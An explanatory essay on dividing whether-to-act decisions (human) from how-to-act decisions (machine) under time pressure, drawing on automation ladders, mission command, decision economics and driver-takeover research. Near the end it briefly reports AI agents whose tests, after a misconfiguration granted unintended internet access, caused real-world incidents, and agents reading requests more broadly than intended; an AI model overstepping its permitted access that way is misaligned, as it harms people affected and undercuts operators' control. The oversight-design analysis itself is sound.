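# Dividing whether to act from how to act between humans and AI under time pressure

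## What is being divided between the person and the machine?

A person and an automated system can share control by having the person decide whether to act, while the machine works out how and carries out the action. Designers use this arrangement when events move too fast for a person to manage every step, but the action is so serious that they do not want a machine to start it alone. Versions of it appear in missile defence, medical devices and the permission prompts of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user.

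In a hypothetical case, a fire starts at night in a company's server room. The room has a system that can flood it with extinguishing gas, which smothers the fire but also drives out the oxygen, so it can kill anyone still inside. A guard at the front desk sees the alarm and has one button. If the guard presses it, a controller (a small computer connected to the pipes) shuts the ventilation flaps, picks which valves to open and in what order, and sets the pressure.

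The guard makes the *go/no-go decision*, which is whether to act at all. The controller determines the *means*, which is everything about how the action happens, including the method, the assignment of targets, the sequence, the force and the tools. Both work within a *decision window*, which runs from the moment someone or something could first detect the situation to the last moment when acting still helps. Suppose smoke first reaches a detector at 2:14:00, and by 2:15:30 the fire will have entered the cable space above the ceiling, where the gas cannot follow. The window is ninety seconds. If the detector takes twenty seconds to trip and the controller needs ten to close the flaps, the guard has the remaining sixty to find out whether anyone is in the room and decide whether to act.

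### When the yes comes early

In 2008 the neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard proposed that an intentional action has three components: what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. They held that these components are partly independent, both as mental operations and in the brain. For example, a person looking at an ice cream and a cake can decide which to eat, when to eat it and whether to eat either.

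The brain evidence for the model is suggestive but fairly thin. Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, pooled 15 imaging studies. Along the inner wall of the frontal lobe, activity linked to deciding whether to act lay further forward than activity linked to the content or timing of an action. But only four of the studies had looked at the whether component, and none had tested all three components in the same people. Zapparoli, Seghezzi and colleagues (2018) did so in *Dissecting the neurofunctional bases of intentional action*. Volunteers in a scanner either followed a cue or chose for themselves between left and right, early and late, or pressing and not pressing. The three kinds of choice drew on partly different regions, with a shared hub in the middle of the frontal lobe. Only the choice of whether to press took reliably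 longer when people made it themselves than when they followed a cue.

All of this concerns one brain making every choice about one button, so it is not evidence that a guard and a controller can divide those choices. The model is useful here mainly as a checklist.

The timing question is hard to notice while the guard is standing at the panel, because pressing the button settles both whether and when to release the gas. A guard who waits for a second alarm is deciding every few seconds whether to press it. The two decisions become separate when the guard approves the release in advance. Suppose that at ten in the evening the guard checks that the server room is empty, locks it, and turns a key to "automatic". If two detectors trip at 2:14, the controller releases the gas. The guard decided whether to flood the room, but the detectors' thresholds determined when, and so, indirectly, did the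 engineer who set them two years earlier. Anyone who approves an action in advance leaves its timing to someone or something else. The approval also relies on the facts as they stood at ten o'clock, and a cleaner with a master key may have gone in at midnight.

### Levels, functions and loops

Engineers have described shared control for decades, but they have mostly asked how much the machine does rather than what is being divided. The best-known description is in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Later authors usually reprint it in a short form that lists ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives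 the person a limited time to veto before acting. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own, and the levels differ only in whether and when it informs anybody.

Level 5 comes closest to the division between whether and how, but it doesn't separate the two. The guard's panel reads "flood zone 2 through valves 3 and 4", and the guard can accept or refuse. The guard might refuse because they want no gas in the room or because they want it to come through other valves, and the ladder doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

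The original table was better on this point. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes it as three pages long, with separate entries for requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. With those entries, a designer can specify that the controller selects an action, the guard approves it and the controller starts it. The popular ten-line version dropped these entries. It also dropped the original title, which restricted the table to "a single elemental decisive step", and later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and teams. Sheridan was surprised that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues also point out that the long version has no function for stopping, even though at its level 6 the computer informs the person in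 time to stop it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single ladder with four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the server room, a detector senses particles, software classifies them as smoke and not dust, the guard or the controller decides to flood the room, and the valves open. This improves on the ladder because it shows how much the guard's yes depends on the machine's reading of the particles. But it does not isolate the go/no-go decision, because choosing to flood the room and choosing valves 3 and 4 both fall under "selecting a decision". If a designer gives that function to the guard, the guard also has to pick valves, and if the controller gets it, the guard no longer decides whether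 to flood. An intermediate level of automation brings back the level 5 suggestion, which bundles the two choices.

Another common vocabulary places the human in, on or out of the loop. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define these terms for aircraft and spacecraft. With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only with a person's approval, which suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts independently while a person receives updates and gives guidance. Hobbs and Li recommend this where human decisions may be too slow. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts by itself, perhaps after some initial guidance, as it may have to when regular communication is impossible.

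These terms describe how much control the person has over the go/no-go decision. They barely cover the means, and "on the loop" is vague even about the decision. It would apply both to a guard who can stop the gas before it flows and to one who can only shut it off afterwards. It would arguably also apply to a guard who turned the key at ten and is now watching a screen.

Treating automation as delegation describes the division best. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) compares two ways of instructing an assistant. One is "Get me to LAX on Monday"; the other specifies the booking site, the non-stop flight, the car and the hotel. The assistant who can work from the first instruction has more autonomy, even if both must show the finished itinerary for approval. The ladder of levels covers only the approval part, which Miller calls the level of authority.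 The delegation model adds the level of abstraction, meaning how high the delegated task sits in a hierarchy of tasks, and the level of resources the machine may use. In this model, a person who delegates a task hands over control of how and when to do it, but can still attach conditions. For example, the person might tell the machine to flood the room but use no more than two cylinders and keep the gas away from the door.

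Authority can also vary from branch to branch of the hierarchy. In Miller's example, a drone has to fly over a target and photograph it. The machine might need approval to launch the drone but have full authority over its route. The server room has a similar hierarchy. The guard makes the top-level decision, whether to flood the room, and the controller makes all the decisions below it about flaps, valves and pressures.

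The tree also shows that "whether" and "how" depend on which action one considers. Opening valve 3 is part of the means of flooding the room, but it is also an action, and the controller alone decides whether to take it. Johnson and colleagues similarly observe that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. Conversely, a company can truthfully claim that a person decides whether to act if it defines the action broadly enough, so the claim means little until the company names the action.

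### What happens to the person's answer

Two systems can give the same guard the same button, but the button may do quite different things in each. The terms below describe these differences.

| Term | Meaning | In the server room |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Nothing happens until a person says yes. | The gas stays in its cylinders until the guard presses the button. |
| Veto window | A person has a set period in which to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. | The controller counts down sixty seconds and then floods the room, unless the guard presses "stop". |
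| Standing authorisation | A person gives the go decision in advance for a defined class of situations. | The guard turns the key at ten, and any alarm from two detectors before six releases the gas. |
| Default on silence | What the system does if no human answer arrives in time. | The guard is out on patrol, and the controller holds the gas or releases it, depending on how its designer set it. |
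| Override | A person stops or replaces an action already under way. | The gas is flowing when the guard spots a cleaner on the camera and shuts the valves. |

Miller's categories of authority match several of these. Under "approval", the machine submits a plan and waits. Under "override", it proceeds until the supervisor steps in, and the two sides may agree on a delay before it starts, which amounts to a veto window. Miller warns that a human intervention might destabilise the system or come too late. An override in the server room has this problem, because if the guard shuts the valves halfway through the release, there may be too little gas to put out the fire and already too little oxygen for the cleaner.

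The default on silence matters more than its place in the table suggests, because it can be the only difference between prior approval and a veto window. Both can use the same screen, guard and sixty-second limit, and they give the same result if the guard answers. If nobody answers, the system withholds the gas under prior approval and releases it under a veto window. A designer who adds "if no reply within sixty seconds, release" to a prior-approval system has turned it into a veto window, even if the manual still calls it prior approval.

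A *false activation* is an automatic action taken without a real threat or need, such as a gas release triggered by dust from a contractor's drill. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when people must approve many mostly harmless actions. A guard who has to approve every fan test and valve check may approve a gas release with as little thought. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can occur without repeated requests, since a guard can believe the word "FIRE" on the panel the first time it lights up.

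### Why divide it here

In 1978 nobody could build a machine that would do the whole undersea job, so Sheridan and Verplank proposed keeping people involved through what they called supervisory control, in which people assign tasks to machines and then monitor them. The present case for the division does not depend on machines being unable to do the whole job, because someone might want the guard at the panel even if the controller could run the entire response unaided.

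The guard decides whether to release the gas because that choice cannot be undone and may mean weighing a possible death against the loss of equipment. That is a question of values, and people will want a person to answer for it afterwards. The guard may also know things that no sensor picks up, such as that a technician signed in at ten to two. The controller decides how to release the gas because it is better than any guard at working six valves in the right order within a second, and that task raises few moral questions. This division also takes less of the guard's attention, because the guard faces one question instead of a dozen.

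It assumes that the choice of valves does not itself decide who gets hurt, and that sixty seconds is long enough for the guard to look at the camera before pressing the button.

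## When does choosing the means also settle whether to act?

If the choice of valves also decides who gets hurt, the guard in the server room has not really decided whether to act. This leads to a general objection to dividing the two decisions. Whether an action is worth taking depends on its consequences, which depend on how someone carries it out. Under the division, the person approves the action before the machine has chosen how to carry it out. So the person does not know the consequences and has approved nothing definite.

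The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The guard has to choose whether to act, and can do that without knowing exactly what will happen. It is enough to know that acting will turn out better than doing nothing, whichever means the controller picks.

### The separation condition

Let not acting count as 0, and give each means a value according to how much better or worse its results would be for the person deciding. Suppose the controller has three ways to flood the server room:

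| Means | Time needed | Worth to the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release: the flaps close, then the valves open in pairs | 40 seconds | +10 |
| Partial release: the flaps close, then half the cylinders empty at once | 25 seconds | +4 |
| Full release: all the valves open before the flaps close, and gas reaches the night shift next door | 8 seconds | −20 |

The controller always picks the fastest means. A guard who says yes while picturing the staged release therefore gets the full release, which is 20 points worse than leaving the fire alone. The guard would have refused the full release if asked, so the choice of means has settled whether to act.

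Now suppose an engineer fits a lock that keeps the valves shut until the flaps have closed. The controller can no longer use the full release, so it picks the partial one. The guard gets +4 when +10 was possible, but saying yes is still better than saying no. The controller's choice now affects how good the result is, but not whether the guard should have said yes.

In general, yes is the right answer regardless of the means only if every means the machine may choose is worth more than 0 to the person, that is, if v(m) > 0 for every m in the permitted set M. Likewise, no is the right answer if every permitted means is worth less than 0. The person's answer depends on the machine's choice only when M contains some means worth more than 0 and some worth less.

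Some risk remains even when the condition holds. A valve may stick during a staged release, though the guard can allow for that in the +10. Excluding some means can also leave none that is fast enough, as the lock does if the fire will reach the ceiling in fifteen seconds. The zero point also changes with the situation. If the fire is about to trap ten people upstairs, doing nothing becomes much worse, and even the full release might be better. Exclusions that an engineer wrote for an ordinary night may then be wrong.

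A less strict guard might agree whenever the average outcome is good. If the three means are equally likely, the average is −2 and the guard should refuse. If the controller uses the staged release half the time, the partial release 40% of the time and the full release 10% of the time, the average is +4.6 and the guard should agree. But the guard now needs to know how often the controller uses each means, which can't be learned by looking at the fire. One time in ten, agreeing will also lead to a full release, which the guard would have refused. If the controller uses the full release mainly when a fire spreads quickly, the 10% figure won't help a guard who can see that this fire is spreading quickly. Averaging makes most sense when the losses are small and fall on the people who also receive the gains, but here the company saves its servers while the night shift breathes the gas.

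### One action under several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man pumping poisoned water into the tank of a house. Moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people in the house are four descriptions of one action. If he doesn't know about the poison, he fills the tank intentionally but does not poison anyone intentionally.

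Similarly, a guard who presses a button marked "extinguish fire" approves the gas release under that description. The same release may also gas the night shift, which the guard never approved. The separation condition therefore applies to the wording of the question, and requires that no action fitting the button's label should be worse than doing nothing.

As with the valves in the server room, a means can be an action in its own right, and in a battle this matters far more. A general decides to take a town and leaves others to decide how. A colonel then has to decide whether to attack across the bridge, a captain whether to shell the mill beside it, and a lieutenant whether to fire at a figure in the mill's window. To the general, all of these are means. If a person decides only whether to take the town and a machine decides how, the machine makes every decision about whom to kill. For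 the machine to do no more than aim the gun, a person has to decide whether to fire at the figure in the window.

The condition helps show where human decisions belong. Working down from the overall task, a person can hand over a branch once everything the machine may do within it is better than not acting. The task "take the town" almost never meets this condition. Where something worse than not acting is still possible, someone has to exclude it or keep a further human decision at that point.

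Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that human approval of each individual strike comes too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person few options. Requiring approval for each of those earlier steps would give up the speed that made the machines attractive.

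### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how someone can keep the right to decide (*formal authority*) and still lose effective control over decisions (*real authority*).

In their model, a principal, such as a chief executive, can approve one project or none, and no project is worth 0. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be very bad for her. A subordinate investigates and recommends his own favourite. She can investigate too, but that costs her effort. If she learns what the projects are worth, she picks her own best one, worth B. If she doesn't, she approves his, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Let E be the chance that she learns the values and e the chance that he does. Before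 subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With B = 10, α = 0.6 and e = 0.9, she expects 7.7 if she has an even chance of learning the values, and the subordinate in effect makes the decision 45% of the time. If her chance drops to one in ten, she expects about 5.9 and he makes the decision 81% of the time, although her right to overrule him hasn't changed.

She approves the proposal unread because she expects 6 from an informed subordinate's proposal and 0 from refusing it, not because she is lazy. If she picked a project blindly, she might pick the disaster. Her approval therefore differs from automation bias, and telling her to be more vigilant will not help unless she also gets information or the time to find it.

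But approving blindly is safe for the principal only because the main model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves her worse off than no project. That assumption is close to the separation condition. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole drop it and let one of three serious projects be harmful to her. An uninformed principal can then still use her authority by withholding approval until the subordinate shows her verifiable evidence that his project is not the harmful one. In another footnote, they consider a project that is good for him and bad for her. If both know about it in advance, the contract should rule it out, and if its effects emerge only later, she should keep a veto.

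This suggests that a guard with sixty seconds should ask for a light that comes on when the flaps have physically closed, which would rule out the −20. An explanation of the valve sequence would take too long and wouldn't help much.

Urgency shifts real authority towards the subordinate. In one version of the model, the principal starts checking a proposal only once she has received it, and delay reduces her profit. She checks for less time when the project has less time left to run, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves at once. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose project would not suit her might gain by proposing it late, although the lateness could make her suspicious.

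Aghion and Tirole's model needs some changes before it fits a machine. The subordinate in their model has his own interests and looks harder for good projects when his boss seldom overrules him, which is the benefit of giving him real authority. A controller works just as hard when a guard might refuse, so giving it authority largely loses that benefit but still means giving up control. The person is now the one who needs an incentive. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, weigh an AI's better-aligned choices against the need to motivate a person to find out what the choices are worth. When the organisation wants that effort, it is more likely to give the person the authority. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the danger of doing otherwise, which is that people "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI frequently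 decides. This is a practical reason to leave the go/no-go decision with the guard, provided that having it makes the guard look at the camera.

### When the machine writes the menu

Military planners already use software to generate options. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about sixteen minutes. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. In the next experiment, DASH-3, the best system took under a minute and 97% of its plans were viable, while people took about nineteen minutes and 48% of their plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

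Given these figures, a commander would be foolish to insist on human planners. But if each plan has a 3% chance of being unworkable, and the failures are independent, a menu of ten will contain at least one unworkable plan about a quarter of the time. A viable plan may also have side effects that the commander would reject. Faster planning doesn't speed up checking, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms the subordinate's e has risen but the principal's E has not. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes one attempt to raise E by building simulation into the US Army's command software, so that commanders can explore plans during live operations. Commanders would then depend on the simulation being right.

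Options missing from the menu are harder to deal with. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users reviewed an AI's analysis of how to increase sales. The AI had considered only past levels of factors such as advertising spending, so it never examined spending more than the company ever had. Every participant missed this restriction, although noticing it took no technical skill. The researchers suggest that the choice may have been buried in the text, or that users could not picture an alternative. A panel that displays "flood zone 2 or zone 3?" could similarly stop a guard from thinking of shutting the fire door and calling the fire brigade.

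The recommendation may also be largely fixed before anyone asks for it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) points out that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers keep the final sign-off. Park gave language models twenty business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Under neutral wording, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the option that put safety, honesty or a similar value first. When Park added pressure, such as a warning of imminent bankruptcy, GPT-5 mini's majority recommendation flipped in 15 of 60 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 1 of 60. A small open model flipped in 20 of 30 eligible cases before its developer's instruction and alignment training and in 5 of 57 after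 it, which suggests that such training produces much of the rigidity.

Most people would welcome some rigidity about contaminated food. Park also tested only the models, so the experiment does not measure how often managers follow such advice. It does show that a manager who approves the recommendation may be approving priorities the vendor chose.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a reasonable test of whether approval has substance. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation. Few people could do all of that in sixty seconds, which is why Annett and Giordano want human influence to come earlier. In their Breaking Defense article, they propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that act on every choice the software makes. The proposed system is untested.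 A constraint can remove the −20 option, whereas a weight only makes it less attractive. With a weight, the software could still choose that option for a large enough gain in speed, and the commander would again be relying on a good average.

### Mission command

The idea of a commander's intent comes from *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out the means. Mission command is the best human precedent for dividing whether to act from how to act. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the approach to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. It also quotes an American regulation of 1905, under which officers were to "leave open the means to be employed" when orders would take long to arrive or their author could not foresee the circumstances. In April 1864 General Ulysses Grant ordered William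 Sherman to break up an opposing Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. The order left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but Grant asked to see a plan as early as possible. Sherman included one in his reply, dated six days after the order, so Grant had a chance to object before the campaign began.

The limits in the commander's intent serve as the permitted set M. They are sometimes tight. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes Australian doctrine that includes the method in the intent, along with the purpose and end state. American doctrine calls for tight control over the flight and landing of an air assault, which need precise timing, and much looser control over a pursuit.

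Still, no commander can list every bad means in advance. Mission command works without such a list because it relies on the subordinate's judgment. An officer ordered to take a village, for example, doesn't need to be told not to shell the field hospital. The U.S. Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding first among its principles of mission command, and holds that trust grows out of shared experience, with few shortcuts.

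Subordinates also have to notice when an order no longer fits the situation. If there is time, they tell the commander what they intend to do and go ahead unless the commander forbids it, which amounts to a veto window. If they cannot reach the commander or an opportunity is about to pass, they depart from the order, act within the commander's intent and report afterwards. When high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily in July 1943, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby. Trained soldiers carrying out a single landing now had to make many separate decisions about whether to attack.

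Subordinates can also refuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, and Aghion and Tirole quote the economist Herbert Simon's view that workers accept a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". People therefore block some of the −20 options even when nobody has written them down. This doesn't always work well, even in an army that has made it doctrine. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* reported General Stephen Townsend as saying that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

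In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force cyber officer, argues that the US military should command AI agents by intent, as subordinates. He has done this at home with dozens of agents that search for underpriced computer hardware. This is some evidence that agents can work from a stated intent when the worst outcome is wasted money.

But Nichols's examples also show how much of the human precedent is missing with AI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a robotics task rated at thirty hours of expert work in all six attempts, then twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has watched a captain handle a hard job can usually trust that captain with an easy one, but that inference fails with these models. Agents that run on the same model can also all fail in the same way at once. Nichols also cites cases at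 Anthropic in which a misconfiguration gave models internet access that their instructions said they lacked, and their tests caused real-world incidents. A good human subordinate who discovered that a supposed training exercise could do real damage would stop and call headquarters.

Nichols would keep such units away from lethal force for now, and argues that commanders must be accountable for what their agents do because the agents cannot be. An agent may also interpret a vague request more broadly than the user intended. Unless a machine can be relied on to notice that an order no longer fits the situation, and to stop or report back, the people who deploy it must either foresee and rule out harmful means or keep a human decision at each level where such means could arise.

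## How much time does a human yes or no need, and when is there too little?

Leaving a decision at a given level to a human only helps if the person has time to make it. Sixty seconds is plenty for the guard in the server room to press a button, but it may not be enough to find out whether a cleaner is behind the racks. Most research on response times measures tasks like pressing the button and records when a person starts to move. The time people need to judge a situation is harder to measure, and the evidence suggests it is considerably longer.

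### Fast reactions

The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a manual for traffic-safety engineers, divides a driver's response to a hazard into four stages: detecting an object, identifying it, deciding what to do and starting to do it. Most estimates of the total time fall between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds, which covers most drivers in most conditions. The World Road Association says drivers need four to six seconds to adapt when a situation is unusual or complex.

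An influential review in 2000 gave more specific braking times: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for drivers who expected a signal, 1.25 seconds for drivers who saw the brake lights ahead come on, and 1.5 seconds for drivers who were completely surprised. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) challenged the idea that such fixed times exist, using recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. It measured urgency by *looming*, which is how fast the image of the vehicle ahead grows relative to its size. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after looming reached a certain level, and sooner when the situation was more urgent.

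The two sets of figures differ partly because reaction time is measured from different moments. The brake lights of the car ahead may come on well before the car starts to look larger. A driver who responds to the change in size seems slow if timed from the brake lights, but quick if timed from when the car starts to look larger. In real traffic, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out, there is often no clear moment to start timing.

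Timing for a go/no-go decision should start when the decision window opens. A radar may detect a closing gap before the driver can see anything alarming, and that interval uses up time in the window even though the driver isn't being slow.

### Taking back control

A person asked to approve a machine's action is often doing something else when the alert sounds. The nearest well-studied case is the *takeover*, in which a driver resumes control from an automated car. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Only five of these experiments used a real car. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

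Designers can control some of this variation. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer than drivers who were not. In a handful of studies, a sound or vibration got drivers to take over about 1.4 seconds sooner than a visual alert alone. Drivers were also one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to make drivers' times vary more, so a system that allows only the average time will give a large share of its users too little.

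Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when experimenters gave them a larger time budget. The average of 19.79 seconds came from an experiment with a sixty-second countdown. Takeover time therefore partly measures how rushed people think they are. Even if drivers respond within two seconds when they have to, two seconds may not be enough.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles to work out how much time drivers need to take back control. It separates physical readiness, such as having hands back on the wheel, from the start of conscious control. Physical readiness takes about the same time in different scenarios, perhaps because it is close to a reflex. Researchers usually date the start of conscious control from a small turn of the wheel or from the brake pedal passing 10% of its travel,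 but a driver can do either before understanding what is ahead.

The time that researchers recommend giving drivers is more informative. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took over after about 2.65 seconds on average, but the recommended allowance was 5 to 15 seconds. That left an average of six seconds between the takeover and the hazard. Drivers use some of that time to slow down or change lanes, so the six seconds overstate the time needed for judgment alone. Still, in a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who were given seven seconds took over in just under three and had low awareness of the situation. Designers can't simply give the longest warning possible, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

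Recordings from real roads also show that danger can continue after a person takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

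These figures show that the moment a person takes over is a poor marker of when they have the situation under control. They don't show that the drivers made things worse, because a closing car needs time to slow down and the gap might have narrowed briefly whoever was driving. These drivers were also supposed to be watching the road already, unlike a guard who looks up from a newspaper.

### Judging a machine's advice in a hurry

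The driving studies measure movement and infer judgment from it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested judgment directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Volunteers played doctors and chose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one that would still work 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine earned a full point and the inferior one earned half a point, so the AI alone would have scored 0.70 on average.

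In the main experiment, 316 people worked for twenty minutes. Some of them saw timers, including one that gave them a recommended sixty seconds per alien. The others worked without a clock. Some saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and some got no advice. (A further group got a random mixture.)

| | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Average score, without and with timers | Share of the AI's poor advice followed, without and with timers |
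|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, scores barely fell under time pressure because the AI's good recommendations kept the average up. The AI would have scored 0.70 by itself. People added 0.07 to that when they had time and only 0.04 when they were rushed, and they followed much more of the poor advice when rushed. If human approval is meant as a safeguard, how well people catch bad recommendations matters most.

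The effect was weaker in an earlier experiment with 159 people, who alternated between blocks with and without timers. The share of poor advice they followed rose from 51% without timers to 56% with them, a difference that could have been chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which would have made the blocks harder to compare. People who get used to answering quickly may therefore keep doing so when they have plenty of time.

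Swaroop and colleagues explain the result as anchoring: people start from the first answer they see and adjust it, and they adjust less when hurried. This fits earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which people who had already given their own answer usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise it. So a hurried guard will probably stick with whichever answer came first, which is the machine's if the panel opens with "release gas". Asking for the guard's own view first would help, but in the experiment it added fourteen seconds per puzzle for the rushed participants.

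All the information in these puzzles was on the screen, and nobody's life was at stake. A guard has to look for some of the information elsewhere, so hurry may harm a guard's decisions more. Training and experience might reduce that harm.

### The time budget

The human decision has to share the decision window with everything the machine does. If W is the length of the window, prior approval is possible only when

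sensing + display + human decision + communication + execution ≤ W.

The estimate that the guard in the server room has sixty seconds to answer subtracts only the time for sensing and execution. It assumes that the panel shows the alarm immediately and that the guard's answer reaches the controller instantly. If the panel takes five seconds and the answer takes one, the guard has fifty-four seconds.

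A car shows how quickly the human share can disappear. Suppose it is travelling at 27 metres per second, about 97 kilometres an hour, when a stationary obstacle appears 60 metres ahead. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

27² / (2 × 8) ≈ 45.6 metres.

That leaves 14.4 metres, which the car covers in 0.53 seconds, so everything before the brakes start to work has to fit into that time. If braking starts after t seconds, the car has 60 − 27t metres left to slow down, and the square of its speed at the obstacle is 27² − 2 × 8 × (60 − 27t). When this number is negative, the car stops in time.

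| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s, an automatic system | 5.4 m | Stops 9 m short of the obstacle |
| 0.75 s, a driver expecting to brake | 20.3 m | Hits it at about 10 m/s |
| 1.5 s, a surprised driver | 40.5 m | Hits it at about 20 m/s |
| 2.72 s, an average takeover | The full 60 m | Hits it at 27 m/s, before braking starts |

After a delay of 1.5 seconds, the car still has 57% of its original energy when it hits the obstacle. These results are somewhat optimistic because they assume full braking from the first instant. Markkula and colleagues found that drivers brake progressively harder, and the brakes also take a moment to reach full force.

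The time a person has to decide depends on the equipment as well as the person. An obstacle must be detectable 86 metres away for a surprised driver to stop in time. That distance rises to 119 metres for the average takeover, and to 235 metres if the driver is to have a full seven seconds. A sensor with a longer range gives the person more time, although its detections may be less reliable at that range.

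### A veto as a race

Under a veto window, the action goes ahead unless the person says no before it starts. Psychologists study a small version of this problem with the stop-signal task. Volunteers press a left or right key as soon as an arrow appears. On a minority of trials, a second signal shortly afterwards means they should not press.

In 1984, Logan and Cowan proposed treating the task as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process, the second signal starts a "stop" process, and the volunteer holds back only if the stop process finishes first. Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues (2014), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, set out the mathematics. If the stop signal comes d seconds after the arrow, the chance that the volunteer presses the key anyway is

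P(d) = ∫ g(t) × [1 − S(t − d)] dt.

Here g(t) describes how likely the go process is to finish at time t, and S(t − d) is the chance that the stop process has finished by then. For each moment, the formula multiplies the likelihood of a press at that moment by the chance that the stop process hasn't finished. It then adds up the results. The later the stop signal, the more often the press happens despite it.

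Researchers use the model to estimate how long stopping takes, because a successful stop leaves nothing to time. In *Dynamic targeting enables domain-general inhibitory control over action and thought*, an ordinary key press took 601 milliseconds on average. The stop signal came about 230 milliseconds after the start, and the volunteers failed to stop about half the time. The estimated stopping time was 348 milliseconds, so stopping would finish about 578 milliseconds after the start. That is just before the typical press, as expected in a nearly even race.

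In a veto window, the machine runs the go process, usually on a fixed countdown. Suppose the countdown lasts T seconds, the machine cannot call the action back during the last b seconds, and the reason for stopping appears d seconds after the start. The person then has T − b − d seconds, and the chance that the veto comes too late is

1 − S(T − b − d).

*Looking before you leap* divides a human response, too, into an early part that the person can still cancel and a later part past the point of no return. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* puts that point about 200 milliseconds before a movement begins. It also warns against triggering critical actions from the brain signals that precede a movement, because the gain in speed would take away people's chance to reconsider. For a machine, b depends on the engineering, and the person with the stop button may not know its value.

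Suppose the guard has a sixty-second countdown in which to press "stop", but nobody can recall the valves in the last two seconds. A cleaner walks into the camera's view after fifty seconds, which leaves the guard eight. If 70% of guards who see the cleaner can recognise the danger and press "stop" within eight seconds, the other 30% veto too late. The length of the countdown is therefore a poor measure of how long the guard had to act on the fact that mattered.

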